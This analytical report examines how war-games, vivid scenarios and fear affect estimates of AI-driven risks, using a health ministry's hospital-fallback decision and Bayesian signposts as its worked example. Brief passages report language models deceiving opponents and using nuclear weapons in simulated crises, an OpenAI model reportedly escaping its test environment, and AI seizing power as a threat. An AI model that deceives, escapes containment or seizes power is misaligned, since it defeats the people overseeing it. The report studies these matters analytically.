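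*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise that most closely matches the ministry's problem. It ran once each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals launch large-scale cyberattacks using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model funded by the players' own government. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model that has few safeguards and that anyone can download.

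At that point the government's influence over FlowGPT's developer is no longer much use. This affects the capability step in the hospital chain, because AI companies can't block or monitor a model that criminals run on their own machines. Measures inside the hospitals would still work.

The officials also spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, and afterwards wanted to agree in advance on thresholds for telling the two apart. Their agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical systems were, so the officials couldn't decide which to protect first. A health ministry could set thresholds and assess its own systems before buying anything, probably for much less than £40 million.

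### Language models as players

Because human games are slow and expensive, researchers have tried using AI models as players. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 national-security experts into 48 teams and gave them a crisis in which Chinese militia boats confront an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. Each team first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of the team's advice. It misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team had to choose a response. Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulated teams in the same game.

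GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, while GPT-4 matched the humans on 10 and GPT-4o on only 9. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the humans to let the weapon handle targeting. Telling GPT-3.5 the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, made it more likely to fire on the Chinese boats.

The simulated discussions were stranger than the choices because the players rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues describe as "farcical harmony". Making every member of a team a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change what the team did. But longer discussions generally led to more aggressive choices.

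All three models are several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence of how current models would play. The pacifist test is still worth repeating with any new model. If a model plays a pacifist and a sociopath the same way, it can't stand in for an opponent with its own aims, and including such an opponent was the main reason for holding a game.

In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another. Without the harmony seen with earlier models, they tried to deceive their opponents and reasoned about what those opponents believed. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in nearly all of the 21 games. It is hard to know whether people would have shown more restraint, because no human teams played the same crises. But Lamparth and colleagues note that when the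 American military first tried replacing human players with computer models, play became more "rational" but also involved more use of nuclear weapons.

For now, models are probably most useful for finding moves. The ministry could have them simulate attacks on its hospitals in several hundred games, pick out the attacks that surprised its officials, and give those to human players to examine. It wouldn't matter much if the models chose some attacks too often, as long as nobody treated the number of times an attack appeared as a measure of its likelihood.

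### What a played outcome doesn't prove

Suppose the ministry plays the hospital game four times and the criminals succeed in three. Each game began with criminals who already had capable AI agents and had decided to use them. The officials gave those two steps together a probability of only 40%, so the chance of an attack is not 75%. Even for the later steps, the result depends on the facilitator's rulings and the odds the designers gave the dice.

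Four games are also very few. No game is a fair random sample of what could really happen, but even if each were, an outcome that never appeared in four games could still have a probability as high as 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 43 games, the number behind the findings on *Intelligence Rising*, the limit would be 6.7%, which happens to be the ministry's original break-even point.

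The players in a war-game aren't the people who would make the decisions in a real crisis. Of the 50 participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, 33 were analysts and only seven were current or former principals, the officials who head departments or hold similar posts. One of the four runs had 11 analysts and one government staff member. The players may well ask the right questions, but a real Cabinet would have more advisers, more to lose and old quarrels that role sheets leave out.

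It also proves little when no player in a war-game makes a particular move. When a reader of *AI 2027* suggested strategies that the story had left out, a member of the project replied that none had come up in its war-games, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. That caveat is fair, and it applies to any war-game in which something doesn't happen.

A single game can still show that a plan has a gap. If the ward managers can't find the printed drug lists in one session, the ministry has a problem to fix, even if the session was unrepresentative. Most of the RAND findings are of this kind, and they are useful even if the scenario, in which 26 people die in Los Angeles, is unlikely.

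### Millennium Challenge 2002

Organisers can also disregard a gap that a game exposes. In 2002, the American military's Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge, an exercise that combined live forces with computer simulation. It involved more than 13,000 people and cost about $250 million. The command wanted to test new ideas about fast, networked warfare against a fictional enemy in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier, which the Americans couldn't intercept, and then attacked their fleet with a mass of missiles and small boats. In the simulation, the Americans lost 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier.

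The controllers refloated the ships and carried on. This was defensible, because thousands of troops were waiting to practise the later stages, and one attack in a computer simulation didn't prove that a real fleet would sink. But the controllers also began to restrict the enemy, for example by making Van Riper's side expose its air defences and forbidding it to fire on some of the aircraft bringing in American troops. Van Riper stepped down as its commander in protest. The Americans won, and the command said that the exercise had supported its ideas. Its own final report later acknowledged that the controllers had constrained the enemy so much that the outcome was effectively scripted.

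The restart did less harm than the claim of success that followed it. Controllers who stop a game after a disaster can report the disaster as a finding and start a second game under a different name. A ministry that has announced its fallback plan will feel some of the same pressure to claim success. Before the first session, it could write down which results would make it change or drop the plan, and ask somebody outside the department to keep the notes. These steps wouldn't stop it from accepting a result and then doing nothing, as governments have done after pandemic exercises.

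### What controlled games can prove

Some researchers think war-games can produce more than a list of gaps. Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider argued in 2022 that scholars of international relations can use them to test theories as well as to develop them. Games let researchers study events with few real cases, such as nuclear crises, and they place experienced people in groups that have to argue and decide, as real governments do. If researchers run the same game many times and randomly vary one condition, they can attribute a consistent difference in the players' choices to that condition.

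Schneider is also one of Lamparth's co-authors, and their Taiwan game follows this design. The researchers randomly told some human teams that the AI weapon was accurate and others that it wasn't, and they varied the training of its crew in the same way. Neither had a statistically detectable effect on the teams' choices. In the second move, they randomly varied whether China wanted to escalate or keep the status quo, and this did change the teams' choices.

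The second result is a limited causal claim. The teams may all have been more cautious than a real National Security Council, but if the caution affected both groups equally, the difference between them could still hold outside the game. The share of teams that chose any particular action is much less likely to hold. RAND's four runs can't support even a limited causal claim, because Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario as they went along and each run had a different mix of players.

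Controlling the game also restricts the players. To keep the teams comparable, Lamparth and colleagues gave them all the same misfire in the second move, whatever they had recommended in the first, so the players couldn't surprise anybody the way Van Riper did. A ministry has to choose between an open game, which may reveal an attack it hasn't thought of, and a fixed one, which lets it compare two versions of its plan.

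The finding that accuracy and training had no effect is weaker than it sounds. If the 48 teams split evenly, each version had 24. If half the teams in one group had chosen an action and three quarters in the other had, the difference would still have fallen just short of statistical significance. Researchers would need more than 100 teams to have a good chance of detecting a difference that large. A health ministry is unlikely to assemble that many for a £40 million decision, so it would do better to hold a few open games and look for the gaps they reveal.

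## Separating a scenario's emotional force from its evidence

An official who spends an afternoon playing out an attack on hospitals will probably find such an attack more believable afterwards, even if the game provided no evidence about how often criminals attempt one. A well-written scenario can have the same effect. This matters to the health ministry because a rise in its estimate from 5% to 9% would change its decision. Psychologists have found several ways a story can raise an estimate without supplying evidence.

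### Why a detailed story seems likelier

Under the conjunction rule, adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable, as the hospital technician example showed, but people's estimates often rise anyway. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported the best-known experiments on this in 1983. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend all diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The typical estimate (the geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together.

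A plausible cause seems to make the difference. Students in the same research estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood in North America drowning more than 1,000 people, but a 3.1% chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that deadly. Other students thought a suspect was more likely to have killed an employee to stop him talking to the police than to have killed an employee at all. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive raises the judged probability most when it is believable but wouldn't have occurred to the reader, which is roughly the kind of detail a good scenario writer tries to supply.

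The two groups' estimates can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which is wrong. Mentioning an earthquake may have reminded one group of a real danger that the other had overlooked, in which case the other group's 2.2% was too low. Similarly, an official who learns from a scenario that most hospitals share a supplier has good reason to raise the estimate for an outage from any cause, but would be wrong to rate the scenario itself as more likely than such an outage.

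Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. People who see both versions side by side are more likely to notice the problem. But someone reading a published scenario also sees only one version, so in that respect the experiment resembles ordinary reading.

### The effect of imagining an outcome

Imagining an event may make it seem more likely, even when the story gives no cause for it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship.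 Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would reach a major end-of-season game.

Carroll also had some students explain the outcome they had imagined, and this made no difference. Carroll's explanation is that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can picture it, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic.

This is modest evidence from two groups of students, and the football effect disappeared when Carroll asked for the team's record over the season. But if the effect is real, a scenario may still seem more likely to readers who reject its reasoning, because they have pictured the dark wards. People could also underrate AI risks that are hard to imagine, such as a company gradually losing control of its own research.

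### How working through many scenarios can inflate them all

Reading several scenarios instead of one can make a reader's judgment worse, even though it seems an obvious remedy. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* reviews a project in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' predictions and checking them against events. In one of the scenario experiments described in Tetlock's 2005 book, specialists on Canada estimated the probabilities of several futures for the country, including some in which Quebec seceded, and worked through scenarios that led to each.

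The futures were mutually exclusive and covered every possibility, so their probabilities should have added up to one, but after the exercise the total was considerably higher. Each scenario made its ending seem more likely, and the experts didn't lower their other estimates to compensate. The effect was stronger among experts who drew on many different ideas than among those who relied on one big theory, even though the first group generally made better predictions. Presumably the first group was more willing to see some merit in each story.

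A ministry that commissions five alternative scenarios for the same decade and reads them one at a time could easily give each a one-in-three chance. Those probabilities total more than 100%, but nobody would notice unless someone added them up.

### What fear does

Frightened people may ignore probability. In 2001 the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid a possible electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. For a possible loss of $20, the median answers were $1 at 1% and $18 at 99%. A minister who thought about hospital attacks as these students did about shocks would buy the fallback almost as readily at a 1% chance as at 15%, though the fallback pays for itself only above 6.7%.

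Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, expect AI doomsday scenarios to cause this kind of neglect among security planners. As an example of where it can lead, they cite the "one percent doctrine", under which American officials were to treat a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty. They connect the doctrine to the government's hypervigilance about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction.

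Fear persuades people. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 groups, totalling 27,372 participants, that tested *fear appeals*. These are messages that try to frighten people into following a recommendation. On average, they moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction, so a typical person who saw one scored higher on these measures than about 61% of the people who didn't. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Messages that depicted a great deal of fear worked no better than moderate ones, although only 21 groups allowed that comparison.

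Telling people what they can do seems to matter more than frightening them further. Messages that assured readers that they could carry out the recommendation, or that it would work, had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without such assurances. The two kinds of message mostly come from different experiments, which may have differed in other ways too. Still, the result fits the complaint that Coxon's post gave most of its readers nothing to do.

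Tannenbaum and colleagues call a message effective if it moves people towards its recommendation, whether or not the recommendation is good. Of the 248 groups, 202 received messages about health, where advice such as to stop smoking or get screened for cancer was usually sound. In AI policy, people disagree about the remedies, and a frightening story could persuade them to adopt a useless one just as well. The assurance that a remedy works therefore needs checking too. "The fallback will avert 60% of the loss" is such an assurance, and the war-game gave the officials reason to suspect that the true figure was 30%.

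### Whether doomsday stories distract from present harms

Some critics worry mainly that doomsday stories make people ignore existing harms. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, a column published in The Intercept six days after Coxon's post, Lennard (2026) called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Lennard found it suspicious that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were calling for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

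*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophes, but no less concerned about harms that AI already causes. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present ones.

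The experiments address a claim about what readers worry about, but Lennard's column is mostly about what powerful people choose to deal with. Worry apparently isn't limited in the way that a parliament's time and a regulator's budget are. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, also treats funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. Testing Lennard's charge would take different evidence, such as how many hours of hearings legislators held on data centres before and after the warnings.

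A ministry can guard against distraction by listing what else the £40 million could buy. If the money could pay to fix an AI triage tool that already misclassifies patients, the list should include that option, even though nobody has written a gripping story about it.

### Experiments on AI risk stories

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less faith in safety testing. Surprisingly, it was unclear whether they had become more worried about humans losing control of AI. The researchers compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones. They also asked different questions about safety testing before and after,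 which may explain part of the drop in faith.

The other 718 participants read neutral articles about AI that either described it in human terms, such as thinking and deciding, or avoided those terms. The wording made little or no difference to their views. Removing every "the AI wants" from a scenario probably won't reduce its force much, since that force seems to come from the events.

In March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes and then discussed his argument with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went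 largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign that they had updated their beliefs. That is possible, but a moving story could also raise people's estimates and confidence without teaching them anything. Newcomers had the most to learn from the talk and the fewest counterarguments, and the survey can't separate the effects of these two differences. It also had no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about that book.

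*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence, although its stories weren't about the dangers of AI. It describes a system that asks people about their lives and helps them write a story in which a disaster happens to them. In one experiment, 894 people either wrote such a story about a cyberattack on satellites, read an expert-written scenario on the same subject, or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Compared with the expert's scenario, the personal story made the risk feel closer by 0.38 standard deviations and raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54.

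The satellite attack resembles the hospital scenario, so these results should interest the ministry. The participants learnt nothing about how often anybody attacks satellites, but they became more willing to pay for protection. This may have been an error, or they may have realised for the first time how much of their day depended on satellites, which is a fair reason to expect a larger loss. The experiment measured only closeness and support for policies, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

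A story can also make a risk feel closer without much changing what people want done about it. A second experiment, with 1,007 people, used personal stories about long waits for a specialist after cuts to science funding. The stories made the risk feel closer by almost the same amount as in the satellite experiment, but they raised support for funding by only 0.16 standard deviations compared with an expert's story. Compared with unrelated writing, the increase wasn't statistically significant.

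A date alone seems to have much less emotional force than a story. In a March 2024 survey experiment described by UC Merced, Americans were each told that AI able to replace many kinds of worker would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those told 2026 or 2030 were not significantly more alarmed than those told 2060.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement and that people respond more to nearer harms, such as lost jobs. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a sequence that appealed to both conservative and liberal focus groups: present problems, then a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, then future catastrophe. Focus groups can't measure how much such a message changes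 people's minds. However persuasive the sequence is, good evidence for the job losses at the start is not evidence for the catastrophe at the end.

### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City and the survivors sicken and die around nearby Lawrence. The film frightened many viewers. President Ronald Reagan, who had seen it in advance, wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed".

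Americans' views on nuclear policy changed little between polls taken before and after the broadcast. Within days, new American missiles began to arrive in West Germany as planned, and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva. Four years later, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing that whole class of missile. The film may deserve some of the credit its admirers sometimes give it for the treaty, but much else had happened by then, above all Gorbachev's rise to power. In the same diary entry, Reagan concluded that the United States had to do everything it could to have a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war. He had believed both before he saw the film.

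The film couldn't have helped him much to choose between policies. News reports mention a crisis over Berlin, but viewers never learn for certain who fired first, so they can't work out whether more missiles or fewer would have prevented the war. The film would have been more useful to somebody planning emergency medicine, because many of its scenes are set in a hospital that is running out of supplies.

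### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a 7,000-word scenario on Sunday 22 February 2026, written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, the S&P 500 index of American shares has fallen by 38% and unemployment has reached 10.2% (Fortune, 2026). Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) summarises the mechanism as a loop in which companies replace office workers with AI agents, the workers spend less, and the companies lose revenue and replace more workers. Eventually people can't repay mortgages that banks had granted based on steady professional salaries.

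The memo opens with a statement that it is a scenario, not a prediction. In the passage reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, the writers say they only wanted to model a possibility that others had neglected. Shares still fell the next day. The Dow Jones index lost 1.7% and the S&P 500 lost 1%, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports that many of the companies named in the memo fell much further. The software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9%, and IBM lost 13%.

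Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". "Partly" is right, because Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026) lists other causes, including uncertainty about President Trump's tariffs and new features in Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, which it links to IBM's fall. The losses among the companies in the memo are weaker evidence of its influence than they seem, because Citrini had picked companies that AI threatened, and those would also suffer most from news of better AI.

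Even if the memo caused the whole fall in the S&P 500, that would not show that investors panicked. Suppose they expected the index to fall by 38% if the scenario came true and to be unaffected otherwise. Raising their estimate of the scenario's probability by 2.6 percentage points would justify a fall of 1%. That is a fairly small change for someone who had never thought about the loop before.

Unlike *The Day After*, the memo gave its readers specific steps to argue about. By Thursday, Fortune had reported a reply from Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, who used current economic data to argue that Citrini had misunderstood both the economy and how fast companies adopt new technology. Fortune treated the reply as a demolition, which goes too far, because data from early 2026 can't rule out a loop that starts in 2027. But investors who had been frightened on Monday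 now had an argument about particular steps, which most frightening stories don't lead to.

### The case for emotional force

A scenario can inform people only if they read it, and emotional force attracts readers. Citadel Securities would probably not have answered the same argument if it had appeared in a dry working paper, and *AI 2027* would surely have found fewer readers as a table of probabilities. Emotional force can also correct people's tendency to round small probabilities down to zero. Montgomery and Nelson point out that American agencies didn't act on warnings about aircraft as weapons before September 2001 because they found the plot highly unlikely. An official who rounds 9% down to zero will turn down a fallback that costs £40 million and would save £54 million on average.

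A vivid account can also convey how bad something would be, which readers may not grasp from a figure. A minister can't learn from "a loss of £1,000 million" what it is like to run a children's ward for two weeks without knowing which patients are allergic to what. If the story leads the minister to check the estimated loss with doctors and revise it, the emotional response has led to a better-informed estimate.

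But a striking scenario also takes attention away from others. Montgomery and Nelson cite the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, who found that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Preparing for it meant keeping missiles ready to launch immediately, which made an accidental war more likely. Montgomery and Nelson think the paper clip story has similarly drawn attention away from more likely dangers, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power.

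The findings on moderate fear suggest that writers could leave out the goriest scenes and persuade about as many people. Their most vivid writing might be better used on the essential steps. In the hospital scenario, one such step could be a nurse reading a wrong dose from a printed list with no reason to doubt it.

### A procedure for correcting an estimate

Readers can check how far a story has moved them, even though they can't switch off their reactions. The procedure below combines remedies for the effects described above. Some of these have experimental support, but the combination is only a proposal.

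Before reading the scenario, each official writes down the probability of a defined event, in this case that hospital computers fail in several regions during the fallback's working life. Suppose one official, who had no part in drawing up the scenario's chain of steps, writes 4%. Officials who have already read the scenario can't recover their earlier view, so they should ask a colleague who hasn't read it for an estimate.

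Somebody else then reduces the story to its essential steps on half a page, leaving out the former technician and the patients' names. The official reads this version, makes a second estimate, and writes down the reason for any change. If the estimate rises to 8% because the official hadn't known that most of the hospitals shared a supplier, the change is legitimate. If the official can't name a fact or a step that justifies the change, the estimate should go back to 4%.

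The wording of a question can affect how often people misjudge probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students gave a higher one. The error rate fell to 31% when the students were also asked what percentage were over 55, to 25% when they were asked for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes. Officials could likewise estimate each step of a scenario separately, and imagine 100 countries with hospitals like theirs instead of using percentages. This may help less with a story than with a survey question, because some of the other errors Tversky and Kahneman studied were much harder to reduce.

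Next, an equally good writer writes a rival story in which an engineer on the night shift notices the AI agent logging in, the supplier cuts the connection, and one region works on paper for two days. Carroll's students tended to predict a win for whichever candidate they had imagined winning, so imagining the rival ending should offset some of the original story's influence. But Tetlock's experts raised all their estimates as they worked through more scenarios, so the official also has to add up the probabilities.

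These probabilities should be for outcomes, not stories, and the outcomes must cover every possibility without overlapping. In this invented case, the official's estimates add up to 125%.

| Outcome during the fallback's working life | Estimate after both stories | Scaled to add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Computers fail in several regions | 8% | 6.4% |
| Computers fail in one region only | 42% | 33.6% |
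| Computers fail in no region | 75% | 60% |

The correction changes the decision. At 8% the fallback would save £48 million on average, more than it costs, but at 6.4% it would save only £38.4 million. Scaling every figure by the same proportion assumes that the stories inflated all three equally, which may be wrong. The official should check what supports the number for each outcome. If there are good records of failures in a single region, for instance, most of the excess must be in the other two numbers. If the total could still be above or below 6.7%, depending on how the official corrects it, the ministry should treat the question as open and decide what evidence would settle it.

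## Choosing signposts that could show the scenario is wrong

Officials who can't tell whether the chance of an attack is above or below 6.7% can decide in advance which events, or signposts, would settle the question and watch for them. Anyone who believes in a scenario can list events that would seem to confirm it, but many of those events would happen even if the scenario were false. The officials also need signposts that would count against the scenario.

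### Two lists for every scenario

The officials can start as Cold War warning analysts did, by listing what an attacker would have to do first. Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* draws on 25 years of work for the American committee that watched for enemy attacks. During those years, warnings failed over Korea, Hungary, Cuba and Czechoslovakia. But the officials also need to know what to expect if no attack is coming.

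The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) is a manual for analysts who face incomplete information and adversaries who hide their intentions. According to *Indicators or Signposts of Change*, a summary of one of its techniques, analysts should list the events they expect if a hypothesis is coming true and the events they expect if it isn't. They should do this for every hypothesis and review both lists regularly. Colleagues who disagree can then argue about the lists instead of each other's judgement.

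*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), which collects work Richards Heuer wrote for the CIA between 1978 and 1986, explains which items belong on a list of signposts. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the analyst draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then looks for the items with the greatest diagnostic value, or "diagnosticity".

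In the hospital scenario, criminals planning to hit several regions would probably try their method on a few hospitals first. If the scenario is false, gangs with AI agents might stick to fraud, which attracts less police attention. In both cases, newspapers would carry stories about criminals using AI to hack, so the officials should use trial attacks on hospitals as a signpost instead of those stories.

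"Criminals rehearse the attack" is still too vague to be a signpost. The officials might rewrite it as: "By 31 December 2027, the national cybersecurity agency confirms that criminals used AI agents to lock the computers of at least three separate hospital groups within one week, in any of ten listed countries. Within 30 days of that confirmation, the director of emergency planning submits the purchase to the minister for a decision."

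The threshold of three hospital groups keeps the officials from counting a single unlucky hospital. The date gives the signpost a deadline, so it can fail to appear, and the agency's statement settles any argument about whether it has appeared. The signpost names the director because a warning that nobody has to answer can be ignored. In the real document, the officials should include the director's name as well as the job title.

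### What a signpost is worth

A signpost is worth paying for only if it could change a decision. To see how much it might be worth, suppose the ministry is also considering a recovery service that unlocks computers after criminals have locked them for ransom. Like the manual fallback, the service costs £40 million and averts 60% of the £1,000 million loss. But it doesn't help if a hostile state wipes the records or an AI agent corrupts them, so only the probability of the criminals' route matters. The officials put that at 5%, below the break-even point of 6.7%, so without further evidence they shouldn't buy the service.

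The officials estimate that the rehearsal signpost would appear 70% of the time if the attack is coming and 10% of the time if it isn't, which gives it a diagnostic value of 7. Imagine 1,000 countries in the same position. The attack is coming in 50 of them, and the signpost appears in 35 of those. It also appears in 95 of the other 950. Of the 130 countries that see the signpost, 35 will therefore face the attack, or 27%. Of the 870 that don't see it, 15 will, or 1.7%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

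P(attack | signpost) = (0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.035 / 0.13 = 27%

Since 27% is above the break-even point and 1.7% is below it, the ministry should buy the service only if the signpost appears. If it didn't watch for the signpost, it would do nothing, at an expected cost of 5% of £1,000 million, or £50 million. If it does watch, it has a 13% chance of seeing the signpost and buying the service, at an expected cost of about £148 million (the £40 million price plus 27% of the £400 million loss that the service can't prevent). It has an 87% chance of not seeing the signpost and doing nothing, at an expected cost of about £17 million. The average is £34.2 million, which is £15.8 million less than if it didn't watch, so the ministry shouldn't pay more than £15.8 million to watch for the signpost.

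This assumes that the ministry can wait for the signpost, still buy at the same price and have the service running before the attack. If the service came too late in half the cases where the signpost gave a true warning, the signpost would be worth only £5.3 million. If the service came too late in more than about three quarters of them, the officials would do better to ignore the signpost.

The 70% and 10% are guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they are fairly far off. If the signpost appeared 20% of the time when no attack was coming, it would still be worth £12 million. It would become worthless only if that rate reached about 52%.

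The table compares the rehearsal with two other events that the officials might watch for.

| Event | Chance if the attack is coming | Chance if it isn't | Probability of attack if the event happens | Probability if it doesn't | Worth to the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers report that criminals use AI to hack | 90% | 80% | 5.6% | 2.6% | £0 |
| Criminals lock the computers of three hospital groups in one week | 70% | 10% | 27% | 1.7% | £15.8m |
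| Police find a gang's written plan to attack hospitals in several regions | 10% | 0.1% | 84% | 4.5% | £2.8m |

The newspaper reports change the probability a little but never raise it above 6.7%, so they can't change the decision. The written plan has a diagnostic value of 100, far higher than the rehearsal's, but police would rarely find one, so officials who ranked signposts by diagnostic value alone would be wrong to choose the plan.

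Several signposts can be much stronger evidence than one, provided they don't share a cause. Two independent signposts, each with a diagnostic value of 7, would raise the probability from 5% to 72%. If the second were just another agency's report of the same rehearsal, the probability should rise only to 27%, as it would with one signpost.

The rehearsal signpost wouldn't change the decision on the manual fallback. The fallback also guards against a hostile state and a malfunctioning agent, each with a 3% probability, so the chance of an outage by any route would be about 31% if the signpost appeared and 7.5% if it didn't. Both are above the break-even point of 6.7%, so the ministry should buy the fallback either way. But if paper charts averted only 30% of the loss, as the war-game suggested they might, the break-even point would rise to 13.3%, and the decision would depend on whether the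 signpost appeared.

A minister who agrees to act on the signpost should know how often it will give a false alarm. In the 1,000 imaginary countries, 95 of the 130 that bought the recovery service, or nearly three in four, would never face the attack. Buying it was still right, but in those countries it would look like a waste afterwards, and ministers who had not expected this might ignore the next warning.

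### Whether the intelligence techniques work

Intelligence agencies have taught these techniques for decades, but the evidence that they improve judgement is mixed. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, ran a trial with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half of them, chosen at random, had half a day's training in Heuer's method. Each analyst then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe, which was enough to calculate the most likely answer.

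Nine of the 25 trained analysts (36%) chose the right tribe, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33%). The training did get more analysts to consider diagnosticity (80%, compared with 32% of the untrained analysts). But only 12% of the trained analysts used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 52% of the untrained analysts.

Heuer's method gives no guidance on such *base rates*, the probabilities that hold before any evidence comes in. This is a serious omission. An official who knew that the rehearsal signpost was seven times more likely if the attack was coming, but forgot the 5% base rate, would put the chance of an attack at seven in eight, or 88%, instead of 27%.

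The method also includes naming future signposts. Eighteen of the trained analysts named 68 between them. Of these, 22 could have confirmed the analyst's conclusion, 19 could have counted against it, and 27 were ambiguous because they could have done either, depending on the circumstances. The analysts don't seem to have favoured confirming evidence. The untrained analysts weren't told to name any signposts, so there is no way to tell whether the training helped.

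The trial was small enough to have missed a modest benefit. Dhami and colleagues expect the method to do even worse on real intelligence problems, which are much messier. That isn't obvious, because the method is partly meant to make analysts think of hypotheses they would have missed, and the trial gave participants all four hypotheses.

In a broader critique of structured techniques published in 2018, Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock argued that the techniques treat each bias as if it ran in only one direction. Analysts who are constantly warned about overconfidence may become underconfident, and Canadian intelligence forecasts have tended to be underconfident. Techniques with many steps can also add random error, since each step requires another subjective judgement. The trial offers some support for this. Nine of the 25 trained analysts reached a conclusion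 that didn't match their own tables, while all 16 untrained analysts whose notes allowed the comparison were consistent.

Six experiments on Heuer's method, taken together, show little or no overall benefit. Mandel worked on several of them and on the 2018 critique, so tests by other researchers would be useful.

Artner, Girven and Bruce were more favourable in their RAND review, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016). They read 63 American intelligence papers, 18 of which used or mentioned a structured technique, and thought the papers built on such techniques considered a wider range of outcomes than the rest. But this was their impression of a small sample, and they didn't check which papers turned out to be right. Earlier experiments they describe gave mixed results. In one pair from 2000, structured hypothesis testing made analysts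 markedly more accurate in one experiment but had little effect in the other.

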